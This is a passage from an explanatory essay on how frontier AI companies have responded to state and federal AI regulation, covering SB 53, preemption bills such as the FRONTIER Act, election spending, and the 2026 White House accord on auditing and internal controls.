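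Rules about data centres are more likely than SB 53 to win residents over, because they can address water and bills. Microsoft addressed water voluntarily in Quincy, Washington, where it put $31 million into a water-reuse plant that it leases to the city for $10 a year. Critics who worry that regulation will make the industry respectable might therefore have more to fear from a good water standard than from SB 53. But concessions on water can fail. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer returned with stronger promises about water use after being refused, and the council turned it down again in February 2026 by 5–2.

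## What AI companies seek from regulation

If frontier AI companies needed the respectability that regulation confers to keep racing, they should want to be regulated. But a company could badly need respectability and still oppose a bill that exposed it to ruinous lawsuits. A better test is whether companies support a law that costs little to obey and lets them easily advertise their compliance. California's legislature has passed one bill of each kind.

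### Company positions on the state bills

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been expensive for large developers because it would have made them liable for catastrophic harm that their models caused. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Almost any company would oppose a new liability, so their opposition is little evidence of whether they seek respectability from regulation. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. He may have been worried about safety, or he may have wanted to slow down OpenAI, which was well ahead of xAI.

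SB 53 is the better test of what AI companies want from regulation. By September 2025 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had left out liability and dropped the audits, and what remained mostly required companies to publish documents they were already publishing. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that companies still complained, mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they opposed the bill because they saw it as a first step towards heavier rules. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to California's 1970 environmental law, which looked like a simple requirement but ended up delaying housing projects with lawsuits.

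On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the bill if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code requires signers to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full, so Californians would have had less information about developers' safety plans. The request looks strange if OpenAI needed California's endorsement, though the company may have wanted respectability and thought that Europe had already supplied enough. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had never set out coherent principles for a federal law, and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

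Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. It argued that the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did, and that without a law these companies might put growth ahead of safety and openness.

The other companies became friendlier to SB 53 after losing the fight over it. When Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI said it was pleased that the law opened a path to harmonising state and federal rules. The final text lets California accept incident reports that companies make under an equivalent federal rule, which is part of what Lehane had asked for. Much the same happened in New York, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad. When Hochul announced a weaker version in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal law.

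Most of the companies had spent months trying to stop or escape the law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they needed the respectability it offered. Critics of weak rules can still fairly say that the companies accepted that respectability once it was available.

Dean Ball told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more. If he is right, companies could need respectability to race and still fight SB 53, because they expected the law to give them hardly any. That would be consistent with the idea that they need respectability, but it would undermine the critics' claim that weak laws provide it.

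### Money for elections

Some of the industry's leaders have spent heavily to keep such laws from spreading. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Meta had put about $65 million into its own funds for state races by early 2026.

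Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its early advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill. Presumably the people who paid for the ads didn't think opposing AI safety rules would win many votes.

AI companies don't all want the same thing from regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded the opposing campaign, though with his own money rather than the company's.

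Legislation is a better measure of what the money achieved than any single race, because candidates win and lose for many reasons. By that measure, the opponents of state laws did badly. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws in July 2026. In September, Newsom signed two more bills, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress had not overridden any of these laws by the November election. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress a month before the vote. The money may have made some lawmakers more timid, but that would be hard to detect.

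### Weak national rules as a shield

The record suggests a revised criticism of weak rules, close to what the AI Now Institute feared in 2025. In this version, companies don't need respectability to race, but they want a weak national law because it would block stricter ones.

A company might fight a weak state law and welcome a similar federal one because the two can have opposite effects on the chance of a stricter law. Leaving aside any effect on the company's reputation, suppose a strict state law would cost it 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. A weak federal law costs 2 to obey, but because it preempts state laws, it lowers that chance to 20%. This reduces the expected cost of the strict law by 10, so the company is better off by 8. A weak state law also costs 2 to obey but preempts nothing. If it makes legislators more willing to regulate and raises the chance of a strict law to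 35%, the expected cost rises by 5 and the company is worse off by 7.

California has given companies some reason to worry that lawmakers will keep seeking more regulation. State Senator Scott Wiener dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, but a year later the state was registering auditors.

The companies' allies in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering any federal rules to replace them. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws passed the House in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans then tried to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill and failed again. Wiener told The New Republic that preemption "keeps coming back". He also expected a bare ban on state laws to end up in court, because Congress normally overrides the states when it enacts a comprehensive scheme. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department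 to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, though a president can't repeal state laws himself.

Since then, members of Congress have offered more and more in exchange.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What companies would have to accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Most state AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
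| Defence bill, late 2025 | Similar, for ten years | Nothing | Supporters gave up |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits twice a year | The sponsors turned its core into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | All three of these at federal level, and emergency orders to suspend a model | Not law by early December |
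| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

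Their second attempt, the FRONTIER Act, came out on 23 July. One aim was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would displace the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or even internal use if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days at first and then 90. A company could be fined $10 million for each day it disobeyed.

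A company that wanted only protection from regulation should therefore support the bill's preemption and oppose its emergency power. But the emergency power also has some appeal for companies, because it would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over catastrophic risk, and it comes with written findings, time limits and a quick hearing. Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June, when it lost two models because of a letter.

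None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Senate draft that Stan described was in trouble by the end of September. In early December 2026, no federal law preempted the state frontier laws. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

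### A regulator that the companies would pay for

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the brokers and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his proposal, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for a new body to test for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

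This goes well beyond disclosure, since such a body could eventually refuse permission. A company that cared only about keeping its legal permission would have little reason to suggest it, unless it expected to have a lot of influence over the body. Such influence is the usual objection to industry funding. Vinh Nguyen and his two co-authors at the Council on Foreign Relations compare the body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also expect the public to distrust a regulator that measures what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs and privacy. If so, the companies could end up with a regulator that protects them from stricter laws but does nothing for their reputation.

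### The White House Accord

The White House's September agreement was much looser. On the 29th, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments the companies made. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should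 police themselves.

It didn't set any dates either, until officials met the companies on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have had a board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

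At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei said that if everyone did this right, "we can win safely". Zuckerberg said about as directly as any executive has that the companies want respectability. But under the accord the auditors report to the board, and nobody has to publish their findings.

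That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would make reviews of advanced models compulsory if the House and the president also approved it. Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

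Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Basu, another critic, summarized its terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord probably did not kill the legislation, because the Senate talks were already stalling. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early that morning, before anyone had signed, that negotiators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the election. Any single objection would have stopped Warner's request, and Cruz had been fighting AI rules for more than a year. The accord did give reluctant politicians a reason to cite for not legislating. It may matter more in 2027, if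 a new Congress wants to legislate and the companies can reply that they already have auditors.

In 2025 California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents, though the audits would not have started until 2030. In the 2026 accord, six companies promised to hire auditors within months. The summer's accidents may have changed their minds. If not, the industry seems to have objected to audits because they would have been mandatory.

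### Telling the motives apart

A company that wants respectability should prefer oversight that outsiders can see and believe, and should accept some burden to get it. The accord's deadlines will be a small test of this. A company that wants public confidence has good reason to choose a demanding auditor and publish the findings, including the embarrassing ones. If it discloses only that it has an auditor, it probably wants something else or thinks public confidence is easy to win.

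A company seeking protection from stricter law would behave differently, backing a weak rule when it displaces stronger ones and opposing the same rule when it doesn't. OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 fits this pattern well, but Anthropic's doesn't, because SB 53 did not protect it from stricter law and it had opposed the moratorium that would have. Companies do have reason to guard against stricter treatment. Lau and colleagues report that by September 2026 Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

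Companies usually give a third reason, that they want one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones. If they mean it, they should accept a national law even when it is stricter than any state's, so their response to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power should help show whether they do. So far, the differences between state frontier laws are not much of a burden. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting New York's shorter one. The complaint is more persuasive about state AI laws in general, which cover subjects ranging from hiring to chatbots for children.

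AI bills have tended to spare smaller developers. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million while it was in the legislature, and the FRONTIER Act keeps its heaviest duties for about five companies. Large companies should have lobbied for the opposite if, as some people suspect, they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million a year, but 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Opponents of SB 1047 such as Andreessen Horowitz claimed to be defending small start-ups when they argued against the bill.

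Sincere concern about safety is the hardest motive to establish, because any company can claim it. It should show in costly acts that no law requires, and in support for rules that would let officials stop the company itself. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Those decisions were expensive, but on the day of the accord the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The two accounts are compatible, since the company's leaders may have become frightened only after the accidents. Anthropic has the better record of supporting laws before it had to, although those laws mostly required what it was already doing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*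 (2026) describes executives in September 2026 calling for regulation more loudly than Trump or Congress wanted, but asking for a law carries the least risk when a company is fairly sure it won't pass.

A company can have more than one of these motives, and people within it disagree. For most of the companies, the desire for protection from stricter laws explains more of their record than the desire for respectability. Anthropic is the main exception.

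Even a clear motive would not show that the race depends on companies getting what they want. They also want lower taxes and faster building permits, but would keep racing without them. Federal preemption of state AI laws offers a rough test, because companies have asked for it and Congress has refused. In the 17 months after the Senate voted 99–1 against it, three states enacted frontier AI laws, and the largest technology companies kept increasing their capital spending. Companies evidently didn't need protection from laws like these to keep racing. They might need it if a state tried to forbid training, but no state has passed such a law.
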